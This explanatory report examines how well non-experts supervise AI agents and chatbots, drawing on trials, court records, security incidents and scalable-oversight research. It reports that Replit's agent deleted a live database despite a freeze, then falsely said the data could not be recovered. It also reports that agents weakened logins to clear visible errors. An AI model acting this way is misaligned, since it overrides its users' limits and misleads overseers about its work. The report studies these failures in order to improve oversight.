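Supervisors can also learn to direct agents better without learning the task. A software developer interviewed by Understanding AI keeps a file with hundreds of lines of guidance for the agent, and said that "every time it does something wrong, we add to this". The teacher and the engineer similarly built up general rules for the agent to follow in any database application. Some of these rules came from the engineer's knowledge of database theory, but others didn't require it, such as the rule that users must be able to restore a backup as well as make one. When the app still accepted impossible birth dates after the first repairs, the pair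 added a rule that nobody can be less than one day or more than 140 years old.

The lawyer could learn in this way from the double booking. Without knowing what a lock is, the lawyer could write in the specification for the next website that two clients must never get the same slot, even if they click at the same moment.

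## How close do non-specialists come to specialists outside programming?

Novices outside programming may have even fewer signs of a mistake, because a dull marketing article or a wrong guess about the cause of a headache doesn't produce an error message, as a faulty program often does. Researchers have tested non-specialists using AI in data science, marketing and medicine, and courts have published many decisions about people who used it to argue a case. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots older and weaker than today's agents. A chatbot's user also has to apply the answers, while an agent can carry out the whole job, so the user's own knowledge may have mattered more in these studies than it would now.

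### Consultants doing data science

In spring 2024, consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) attempted data science tasks in a trial of ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-4 model. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports the results for the 487 who finished. More than 60% of them had never written code or knew only the basics. The researchers randomly assigned some consultants to get ChatGPT and a short lesson on prompting it. The others had a lesson on using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists took part without AI.

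Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes per task. BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if the consultant simply let it answer. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants scored below the data scientists on average.

| Task | What it involved | Gap without ChatGPT | Gap with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
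| Coding | Writing Python code to clean and combine two sets of data | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | Finding errors in an analysis, reading graphs, working out probabilities | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | Using past football results to measure how predictable matches were | 43 | 26 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 49 points in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction (17 in some calculations). The 14-point gap in coding was not statistically significant, and Wiles and colleagues conclude that the consultants did as well as the data scientists on that task. But few data scientists took part, so the true gap could be from zero to about 30 points.

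The coding score also gave credit for each correct step. The task was to name the five customers with the highest average cost. The researchers had planned to count only fully correct answers, but just five of the 167 consultants who submitted an answer using ChatGPT produced one, and nobody without ChatGPT did. Partial credit is a reasonable way to measure skill, but the other 162 consultants would have given a wrong list to anyone who needed those names.

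The benchmark for the prediction task has a different problem. The task had no single right answer, so the researchers scored each consultant by how far their answer was from the closest data scientist's answer. The data scientists' answers apparently counted as perfect by definition, however much they disagreed with one another. Some of the remaining 26-point gap may therefore reflect a legitimate choice of method that no data scientist made.

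Coding experience still helped some of the consultants who had ChatGPT. In statistics, competent coders outscored people who had never coded by about 24 points when neither group had ChatGPT, and by about 8 when both did. In prediction, where people had to choose their own method, ChatGPT raised competent coders' scores by 27 points, but raised the scores of people who had never coded by only 9. The 9-point gain could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the two gains could be too, so this is only weak evidence that ChatGPT helps novices less when they have to decide how to approach a problem.

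A current agent could very probably clean and combine the two datasets without help. The trial is now more useful as evidence of what people add when the AI system is not quite good enough to work alone.

### Checking an AI system's statistics

One part of the statistics task tested checking directly. The consultants had to find the mistakes in a plan, presented as AI output, for predicting whether a couple would take out a mortgage. Those with ChatGPT scored about 3 points below the benchmark, compared with 42 points below for those without it, a gain of 39 points, give or take 16. ChatGPT helped much less with reading graphs (19 points) and with probability (7 points).

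This result is more encouraging than Virk and Liu's, in which marketing and sales professionals missed many flaws in an AI system's data analyses. The consultants could ask ChatGPT about a step that puzzled them, although the researchers had told them not to paste in the questions. They also knew there were errors to find, which a supervisor reviewing a finished product usually doesn't know. An AI model graded some of the written answers. A data scientist had validated its grading, but it might still have favoured answers that sounded like its own.

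At the end of the trial, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The two groups scored about the same, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers had learned less with an AI assistant than without one. Wiles and colleagues' comparison shows only that the ChatGPT group learned no more than the others, who had used web search for the same tasks. They conclude, more strongly, that the consultants retained little or no knowledge. The quiz was also a rough measure of data science knowledge, since one question asked for the chance of getting three heads in three coin tosses.

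Working with ChatGPT made the consultants worse at predicting what it could do. The researchers asked them how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. It could not solve four of them, such as choosing the best next move in noughts and crosses. Consultants who had not used ChatGPT in the trial gave it a 65 to 75% chance on those four, and those who had used it gave estimates 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Before the tasks, the groups had been about equally confident.

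Oddly, people trusted ChatGPT more after using it on tasks it couldn't do alone. Perhaps they noticed where it helped them but not where it misled them. Wiles and colleagues found little sign that this kind of overconfidence hurt performance, since consultants who were overconfident beforehand gained only slightly less from ChatGPT. But these were exercises, and the results had no consequences for anyone.

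### Software developers writing marketing articles

The consultants had AI and the data scientists didn't, so the trial can't show how much a specialist's skill still helps when everyone has the same tools. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, gave AI to specialists as well. They ran their experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, no later than the summer of 2025, using a generative AI tool made for the company.

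The 78 participants belonged to three groups. The first regularly wrote articles for IG's website. The second were marketing specialists who had never written one but knew roughly what the writers did. The third were data scientists and software developers, who would be well placed to supervise a coding agent but were novices at this task. Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI, and IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings in Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

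| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Data scientists and developers | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

AI eliminated the differences between the groups in planning and brought the marketing specialists level with the writers on the finished article. The data scientists' and developers' plans scored a point higher with AI, but their articles were no better than those their colleagues wrote without it, which averaged 3.42. The 78 people were split across six combinations of group and tool, an average of 13 in each, so the small differences in the table are not meaningful and even the half-point gap in the last column is a rough estimate.

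The researchers interviewed the participants and concluded that AI helped with planning but not with writing because planning is easier to judge. A plan follows a template, and a person only has to recognise whether a proposed topic is good enough. Writing requires many small decisions about tone and emphasis, which depend on knowing what marketing articles are for.

The data scientists and developers tended to write as if they were producing technical documentation. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) describes how these participants cut the AI's text until it was too short to rank well in search engines, and removed lines inviting readers to act because they seemed unnecessary. One data scientist didn't understand the opening lines the AI had suggested and "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Bojinov, who worked on the experiment, and Candelon, who worked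 on the BCG trial, stress that this group was highly capable with AI tools. The group lacked knowledge of marketing.

According to Harvard Business Review, however, many of the same group copied the AI's suggestions into their articles. If people mostly spoiled good drafts, they should have left the text alone. But if they mostly pasted in mediocre drafts, they needed someone who could improve those drafts. Executives could have told the two explanations apart by rating some unedited drafts alongside the finished articles.

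The marketing specialists are the most interesting group for anyone who supervises work they don't do themselves. They had no experience writing these articles, but IG's former head of data and AI told Harvard Business Review that they knew what good content looked like. That knowledge seems to have been enough, at least with this tool.

### Members of the public assessing symptoms

A medical trial did measure how well the AI systems performed by themselves. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public doctor-written descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command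 R+) or to a control group, who could use any source they liked.

When given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

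The conversations show part of the reason. Participants often left out important details, and their final answers sometimes omitted a relevant condition that a model had mentioned. In the terms used for coding agents, they had trouble both specifying the task and judging the result. A doctor's training helps with both, because it teaches which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to take seriously. But the trial didn't include doctors using the same models, so it can't show how much closer doctors would have come to the models' own scores.

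The 60-percentage-point gap in naming conditions overstates how much people worsened the results. When the models worked alone, they had the doctors' complete description, which no real patient can provide. Participants had to decide which details to give the model for an illness they were only reading about. People with real symptoms might describe them better, or they might be too frightened to describe them well. Newer models may also ask better questions, so patients would have less need to know what is relevant.

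Bean and colleagues also had AI systems play the patients and found that these conversations did not predict how real people would fail. This is a reason to be cautious about *SWE-Clar* and most of Zhou and colleagues' tests, in which AI systems played the clients.

### Invented cases in court filings

Court decisions provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Language models sometimes invent legal precedents, and people cite them without checking that they exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

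*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counted 1,058 U.S. cases in the database at the start of June. About 60% came from people representing themselves and 40% from lawyers.

Filings with invented citations may have peaked. Charlotin's figures show 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though the latest figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The earlier *Who Checks the Citations?* (June 2026) described a steady rise in such filings and found that error rates had not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next.

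It is tempting to work out from these numbers how much legal training helps. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves in federal civil cases rose from 11.33% to 16.94% after generative AI became widely available. If people without lawyers bring 17% of the cases but account for 60% of the invented citations, they would seem to be about seven times as likely to file one:

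(60 ÷ 17) ÷ (40 ÷ 83) ≈ 7.3

This figure does not compare error rates, mainly because nobody has counted the filings that each group wrote with AI. It also mixes federal plaintiffs with cases from all American courts and does not account for how many documents each group files.

Some researchers have estimated AI use by running complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, through detection software. *The New Pro Se* estimates AI use in 13.9% of self-represented complaints in certain kinds of federal case since generative AI arrived, excluding those written on standard forms. *Pro Se Automation* gives more than 18% for a sample of federal complaints from 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt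 collection. Detection software makes mistakes, and checking complaints misses later filings, which can also cite invented cases. For lawyers, Hicks cites an industry survey in which most legal professionals used general-purpose AI at work, but that could mean anything from drafting a brief to tidying up an email.

The number of invented citations is also uncertain. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, notes that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach the legal databases. In other courts, a judge may miss an invented case or not mention it. Nobody knows whether courts are more likely to catch invented citations from lawyers or from people who represent themselves.

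The 800 cases do show that legal training doesn't prevent this mistake. Checking whether a precedent exists takes no training, since anyone can paste the citation into a free search page run by the Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for. The lawyers could have checked and didn't, whereas people representing themselves may not have known that a chatbot could invent a case or that a free way to check existed. *The New Pro Se* found that complaints flagged as AI-written contained more citations than others and came disproportionately from people filing for the first time.

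Other legal mistakes are harder for a novice to catch. Hicks describes citations to real cases that don't support the point at issue, which someone has to find by reading the cases carefully. He also describes citations to cases that a later court has overturned, which usually take a paid research service to find. Weak arguments are the hardest to catch. In research that Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. For these errors, Hicks recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case. A brief with these errors looks like ordinary legal writing and wouldn't normally end up in Charlotin's database, so its counts are of little use for studying the errors where a lawyer's skill matters most.

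### When distance from the task mattered

Lacking expertise in the task mattered least when people had something definite to judge. Novices with AI could choose a sensible outline for an article and find mistakes in a statistical plan when they knew it contained some. Expertise mattered more when people had to decide which facts the AI system needed, as the patients did, or which parts of a draft were worth keeping, as IG's developers did. The weak gains in prediction among consultants who had never coded fit this pattern but add little evidence for it.

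The marketing specialists at IG had never written the articles, but they could still produce good ones with AI, apparently because their own jobs had taught them what a good article was. This suggests that a supervisor who "can't do" a task may still be able to judge the result. Bainbridge had little reason to separate doing the work from judging it, because her operators learned to recognise good work by doing it. The tax lawyer is in much the same position as the marketing specialists when judging the booking site's wording or cancellation rules, but is closer to IG's developers when checking who can open whose booking.

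Better AI systems will probably narrow the gap in results between near and distant supervisors, because their drafts will leave less to improve. A developer who tends to make marketing copy worse may then do best to publish whatever the AI system writes. This could well produce better articles, but the developer would no longer be supervising the work.

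## What happens when non-programmers put agent-written software into use?

Hardly anyone depended on the software in the experiments described so far. Once patients or customers use a program, a hidden fault can expose or destroy their data, and the person who commissioned the program may first hear of the fault from a stranger.

### A platform for a healthcare practice

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes software that a healthcare practice uses for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. Coding agents wrote it for an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and checked her account against six months of project records where possible.

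The operator built up her way of supervising as failures revealed weaknesses, and eventually each change went through six steps.

1. At the start of a session, the coding agent reread a rulebook, the lists of current tasks and known issues, and files describing recurring procedures. It remembered nothing from earlier sessions, so these files carried the lessons forward.
2. The operator described the feature she wanted. The agent proposed an approach, and she approved or revised it before any coding began.
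3. The agent made the change, which had to pass the project's tests.
4. A separate agent that had not seen the first one's conversation reviewed the change.
5. The change went to staging, a private copy of the platform, where the operator tried it out.
6. If she was satisfied, she approved it for release to the live platform.

She also occasionally started new agents to look for problems across the whole system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, and each answered without seeing the others' replies. When she confirmed a fault, the agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a test. It could propose lessons for later sessions, but only the ones she approved were kept.

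The agents could access the code, the test data and the staging copy. The system's design and file permissions kept them out of the live data, so protecting it did not depend on the agents obeying an instruction.

The operator delegated the coding and most of the technical review, but kept the decisions about what went live and what future agents would read. She could do this without understanding every choice in the code, but according to Ferris and Bonilla, she had to know what each check covered and how much its result could prove.

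The supervisor could check in staging whether a scheduling page worked, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or whether an audit had run to the end. She depended on tests, monitors and reviewing agents to check things like these. The builder and the reviewers were all Claude models, so they may have overlooked the same problems.

### Testing the tests

A test that cannot fail will pass even when the software is broken. The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She had specific failures recreated on purpose and confirmed that the matching test then failed. For example, someone checking a payroll test would remove the rule that stops employees from opening each other's payslips and then run the test, which is of no use for catching that failure if it still passes.

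Software engineers use the same idea in mutation testing, in which a program makes many small changes to the code and counts how many of them the tests detect. A non-programmer can understand the result without reading code, but has to trust that the agent introduced the fault. The method also can't reveal that a test is missing for a failure nobody has thought of.

To look for such gaps, Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside lists that no one had consulted when creating the checks. Three listed common security weaknesses, and the fourth listed relevant provisions of US health-privacy law. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

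This is an impressive result for someone with no training, but it does not show that the platform was secure. Fifteen items had no check at all, and an intruder needs only one way in. An item can also count as covered even if its check doesn't work or tests a different page from the one with the fault. Ferris and Bonilla add that the lists are public, so the models may have learned them in training. The checks are just as useful to the practice either way, but the operator's process may not have uncovered these concerns independently, and it may do worse on risks that no public list describes.

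### Where the checks failed

Several monitors were supposed to show that the platform's backups worked. They checked whether intermediate steps had run, but not whether a usable backup existed. A backup job can start on time and finish without an error, yet leave a file that nobody can restore.

An audit stopped running and produced no failure message. To the operator, this can look much like an audit that ran and found nothing.

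Another report's pass rate counted only the checks that returned a result. Suppose 100 checks should run, ten crash without reporting a result, and 88 of the other 90 pass. The report would show a pass rate of 98%, although only 88 of the 100 checks passed. As more checks crash, the pass rate becomes less meaningful and may even rise.

In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly triggered an automated repair. The repeated repairs disrupted the practice's operations, though the platform had been working properly until then.

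### Four questions to ask of any check

Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents. They apply just as well to the tax lawyer's booking site.

1. Does the check look at the outcome itself, or at something that usually accompanies it? A message that last night's backup finished is weak evidence. It is much better to restore the backup to an empty copy of the site and look for yesterday's bookings.
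2. Is there evidence that the check ran? A report should give the time of the last run, so that an old result doesn't pass for a new one.
3. Would a missing result be noticeable? The report should state how many checks were due as well as how many passed.
4. What can the check do if it is wrong? A false alarm that sends the lawyer an email is a nuisance, but one that restarts the server or deletes records can do more damage than the fault it was looking for.

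Anyone can ask these questions, and the lawyer could judge most answers to the second and third. Answers to the first are harder to judge, because a lawyer who doesn't know that a backup file can exist and still be useless will accept the file as proof. The operator seems to have learned such things mainly from incidents, which is risky when patients' records are involved.

It is also unclear how far her results would apply to other people. The study covered one operator and one platform, and her workflow kept changing. She had helped create both the software and the system for supervising it, which may have made the account too favourable, although the project records partly guarded against this. Nobody compared her platform with one built by engineers, or by a non-programmer who took fewer precautions, so Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the workflow reduced the number of faults.

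### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted a lot of attention in January 2026. Its founder said, "I didn't write a single line of code". *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way to read and change its entire database.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. On sites of this kind, the visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that is meant to be public and that anyone can find in the page's code. These sites protect their data with row-level security, database rules that determine which rows of a table each user may read or change. Moltbook's database lacked these rules, so the public key gave everyone full access.

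The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations and 1.5 million access tokens. An intruder could have used the tokens to take over any account. Some of the private messages contained keys to other services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook.

The founder could see agents registering and posting, but the missing rules did not affect what appeared on the screen. Wiz and the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly each found the problem independently.

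Fixing it took four rounds over about three hours. After the first repair, outsiders could no longer read the most sensitive tables, but Wiz showed that anyone could still edit other people's posts. After the team blocked that, Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with over 29,000 additional email addresses. The site presumably looked much the same after each repair, so someone had to keep testing it from outside.

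A developer who knew Supabase would very probably have caught this fault by requesting some data without logging in, as Wiz did. Moltbook is better evidence of what happens when nobody makes a skilled check than of what happens when the supervisor lacks the skill to make one. The founder wrote no code but may still know how to, and claimed to have had a vision for the technical architecture.

### Missing access rules in apps built with Lovable

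The same fault had already appeared in many applications made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from descriptions. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports finding the fault in March 2025 on Linkable, a site that turned people's LinkedIn profiles into web pages. Palmer obtained the email addresses of about 500 users by changing a request that the site sent to its database.

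Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to try the same thing on 1,645 projects from a showcase of Lovable sites. It found inadequate rules in 170 of them, about 10%. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it would have missed faults deeper inside a site. It may also have counted some tables that their owners meant to be public.

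Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, which is a reason for some caution. However, an engineer at Palantir independently found the same weakness and extracted people's home addresses and how much they owed.

The owners of these sites saw their own data displayed correctly, with no sign that a stranger could get it too. In April 2025, Lovable added a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. A rule that lets everybody read everything would pass. The healthcare platform's backup monitors had the same flaw. Such a scan may be worse than none, because it reassures owners who have no other way to judge whether their data is secure.

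A month later, Palmer tested Linkable again. The rules now seemed to work for users who were logged in, but when Palmer removed the login details from a request, the database still accepted it. Palmer could also add a record marked as paid without paying. By Palmer's account, a Lovable employee was maintaining the site at the time. That person presumably knew more about such rules than most of Lovable's customers, so even a supervisor with the skill to find the fault might have missed it.

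The public record of the vulnerability, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. This arrangement makes sense for a customer who employs developers, but a non-programmer who has never heard of access rules is unlikely to be able to protect the data, even after agreeing to do so.

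Owners who know about the fault can check for it without reading code. The advice in Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) includes trying to open private data while logged out or logged in as someone else, and some database services let an owner impersonate a user for this purpose.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days and more than 100 hours using Replit's coding agent to build an application for SaaStr, the business community he had founded. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin discovered the deletion himself.

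By its own account, SaaStr hadn't realised that the version it was testing and the live version shared a single database. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing things, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but it ran destructive commands when some of its queries came back empty. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent admitted this when Lemkin asked.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described how to restore an earlier version, including the database. SaaStr got its data back, but says the agent's answer nearly prevented this. The agent had no access to the documentation, but Lemkin could have read it without any programming skill.

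The supervisor could see that the database was empty, but not the setup that had made the deletion possible or, afterward, that the deletion could be reversed. A skilled developer would probably have asked early on whether testing could affect live data, and kept a separate backup. But even a skilled developer might not have been able to make the agent obey. SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time.

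Lemkin's level of programming skill is uncertain. Fortune (2025) called him a software engineer, while TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* called him a venture capital investor. SaaStr presents the episode as a test of vibe coding without a developer.

The healthcare operator's agents could not have deleted her live data in this way, because they had no access to it. Restricting access would have protected SaaStr better than the eleven written warnings did. Replit has since built this restriction into its service. Within days, it announced separate databases for testing and live use, with the agent limited to the test database by default. Its documentation now describes the two databases separately, and *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that the automatic saved versions include connected databases, so customers are protected even if they have never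 considered the risk.

### How common are such faults?

Failures like these become known because someone notices and publishes them, so they can't show how often such software goes wrong. Two surveys from 2026, one broad and one careful, offer better evidence.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that Red Access, an Israeli security company, found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. Axios opened several itself, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. PPC Land, drawing on WIRED's report of the same research, gives a lower figure of nearly 2,000 apps that appeared to expose private data, out of about 5,000 with practically no access control.

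Lovable and Base44 complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate. Replit and Base44 also objected that a public app isn't evidence of a security flaw, since users can choose to make their apps public. But on some of the tools, apps were public unless the owner changed a setting. An owner could check whether an app was public by opening its address in a browser where they weren't logged in, so many of these exposures were easy for a non-programmer to find, unlike the ones at Moltbook.

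In a careful study, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng found weaknesses in 91% of the web applications they sampled. They selected public GitHub projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and drew a random sample of 200 from the 984 web applications that were online. Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and unconvincing cases, two of the researchers examined the rest and counted a weakness only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

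Broken access control affected 64% of the applications. The researchers used the code, its history and its comments to work out how each weakness arose.

| How the weakness arose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 55.5% | A page displayed outside text without making it safe, so an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser |
| The agent designed for a demonstration | 14.7% | An app stored login tokens in a form that anyone could decode |
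| A protection didn't reach the whole program | 9.3% | A new check left 11 older entry points open |
| A repair for a visible error weakened security | 8.4% | A login error led to a second login route with a built-in password |
| The agent left a security step to the user | 6.1% | A user published backup files containing customers' details along with the code |
| The agent postponed a task and never returned to it | 4.2% | A login page accepted any password |
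| Insecure instructions or invented technical facts | 1.9% | An app "encrypted" a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

The researchers probably rarely saw what people typed to their agents, so the first row is partly inference. Still, the fourth row should worry anyone who relies on re-prompting, because when the supervisor reports a login error, the agent can remove the error by weakening the login, and the site then appears to be fixed.

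The survey selected applications by how much of the code AI had written, not by who had asked for it, so some of the owners were probably professional programmers. Its results can show how often applications built this way have serious faults, but not how many of those faults a more skilled supervisor would have prevented.

### Can a better request prevent them?

Deng and colleagues also tested what would have helped. They chose 70 of the weaknesses, restored each project to its state before the weakness appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. None of the requests mentioned the relevant security rule. They tried eight set-ups, running each three times per weakness.

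| What the researchers changed | Runs in which the weakness came back |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra) | 26% |
| Said the code should be ready for production | 11% |
| Gave the agent a ready-made guide to security | 12% |
| Asked for well-structured code | 23% |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 24% |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 46% |
| Used a weaker model | 40% |
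| Used a stronger model | 26% |

The two most effective changes were asking for production-ready code and providing the security guide. Any novice can make both, since the request takes a few words and someone else has already written the guide. Asking the agent to check its own work made almost no difference.

Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. The researchers think the agent followed them too literally and used less of its own judgment about security. An expert worried about access rules would have mentioned them, so this doesn't show that technical knowledge is harmful. Andročec's paragraph of security requirements, for instance, cut the serious problems reported in the agents' own code by nearly half. But a novice who copies technical language without understanding it may get worse results than one who describes the purpose plainly.

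Even an 11% rate leaves considerable risk. Among the applications with weaknesses, the median number was six. If an agent has six separate opportunities to repeat a weakness, with an 11% chance each time, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.89⁶, or about 50%. At the original rate of 26%, it is about 83%. The experiment used places where an agent had already failed once, so the risk for an average feature is probably lower. But it counted only the chosen weakness, so it would have missed any others that a run could have introduced.

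In 90 of the 434 runs in which the weakness came back, the agent had recognised the risk and produced the insecure code anyway. It often left a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. A developer might act on a comment in the code, but a non-programmer who never opens the code won't see it, and may not know what to do about a warning they do see.

### Is professional software any safer?

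The choice of statistic can make agent-written software look far worse than professional software, or no worse at all. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks web security risks, reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in the survey. Deng and colleagues give both figures but warn against comparing them directly, because the datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for faults. The survey's four AI audits followed by expert review are likely to find much more than a routine scan.

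Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), on the other hand, found flaws in 93.5% of applications that had been active for at least a year. That would put professional software slightly above the 91% for the vibe-coded applications. But Veracode sells security scanning, and its figure counts what scanners report, including minor flaws and some that nobody could exploit.

Closer comparisons of the code itself have produced conflicting results. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched AI-written code with similar human code and ran the same scanner on both. The AI-written code produced fewer alerts per 1,000 lines (10.0, compared with 13.6 for the human code) but about as many high-risk alerts.

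*Compared to What?* (2026) found the opposite for files that set up servers and other infrastructure. Among files matched by size, every AI configuration tested had 3.2 to 3.9 times the human rate of security findings. The gap was widest for the smallest files and was not statistically significant for the largest.

The two results could both be right, since the studies examined different kinds of code. Supervision may also explain part of the difference. The infrastructure files came straight from the models, but someone had chosen to keep the repository code and may have reviewed and corrected it first. If so, the more favourable result partly reflects the skill of the people who accepted the code, and a non-programmer shouldn't expect to do as well with the same model.

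## Can the checking be turned into judgments a novice can make?

Many methods for supervising AI systems rely on the idea that judging work is easier than doing it. This is true of a sudoku. Solving one can take an hour, but anyone who can count to nine can check a finished grid in a few minutes by making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit once. The check is easy because these rules cover everything that could be wrong with the grid and take no skill to apply.

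Software rarely comes with such rules. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which someone asks ChatGPT for a function that opens only files in a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir". This looks right and works for ordinary files, but the code would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-private", because their locations start with the same characters.

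Checking work is easier than doing it mainly for people who already know what could be wrong. A programmer who knows a particular kind of bug can spot it in a function faster than they could write the function, but a non-programmer probably can't spot it. Similarly, a client can check the names and the fee in a contract but is unlikely to notice a clause that no court would enforce.

Once someone mentions the second folder, though, most people can see the problem. So a novice who can't judge a whole program may still be able to make smaller judgments that help show whether it is correct. Researchers have tried to make this possible by showing people examples of what a program does, splitting its code into parts, having two AI systems argue about an answer, and having an AI system list the faults.

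### The sandwich test

To test such a method, researchers need to know the right answer while the people using the method don't. In the sandwich test, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task that an AI model can do better than most people but less reliably than experts. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from experts, who grade the results only at the end. If a method works on many such tasks, people have some reason to trust it on tasks that no expert can grade.

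Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a small proof of concept in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight usually refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI on work they couldn't judge unaided. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions from specialised exams while chatting with a language model. Another five used the model to answer questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story. Each group also answered 100 questions without the model. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts.

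| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimated) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model alone. But the results come from only eight people, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had outperformed the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor wouldn't. When the group's combined answer to an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

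Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and found a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits people who gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even though the person never judges the model's reasoning. It stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can.

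Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger test with 192 people and questions that few of them could answer, on law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model, GPT-3.5, was usually but not always right. They scored 55% before talking to it and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

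Participants still got 72 of the 192 cases right in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several questions. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Catching contradictions will work less well on newer models if those models contradict themselves less often, and it can't expose a mistake that a model makes consistently.

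### Choosing examples instead of reading code

A person who can't read a program may still know what it should produce. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) used this knowledge to let non-programmers choose between database queries, which are short programs that look up data in tables.

1. An AI model writes several candidate queries for a request in ordinary English.
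2. A search program invents a small table on which the candidates give different results.
3. The person sees the request, the table and the results, and picks the result that looks right.
4. The system raises the probability of the candidates that gave this result and lowers the others.
5. It repeats the process with new tables until one candidate is probable enough.

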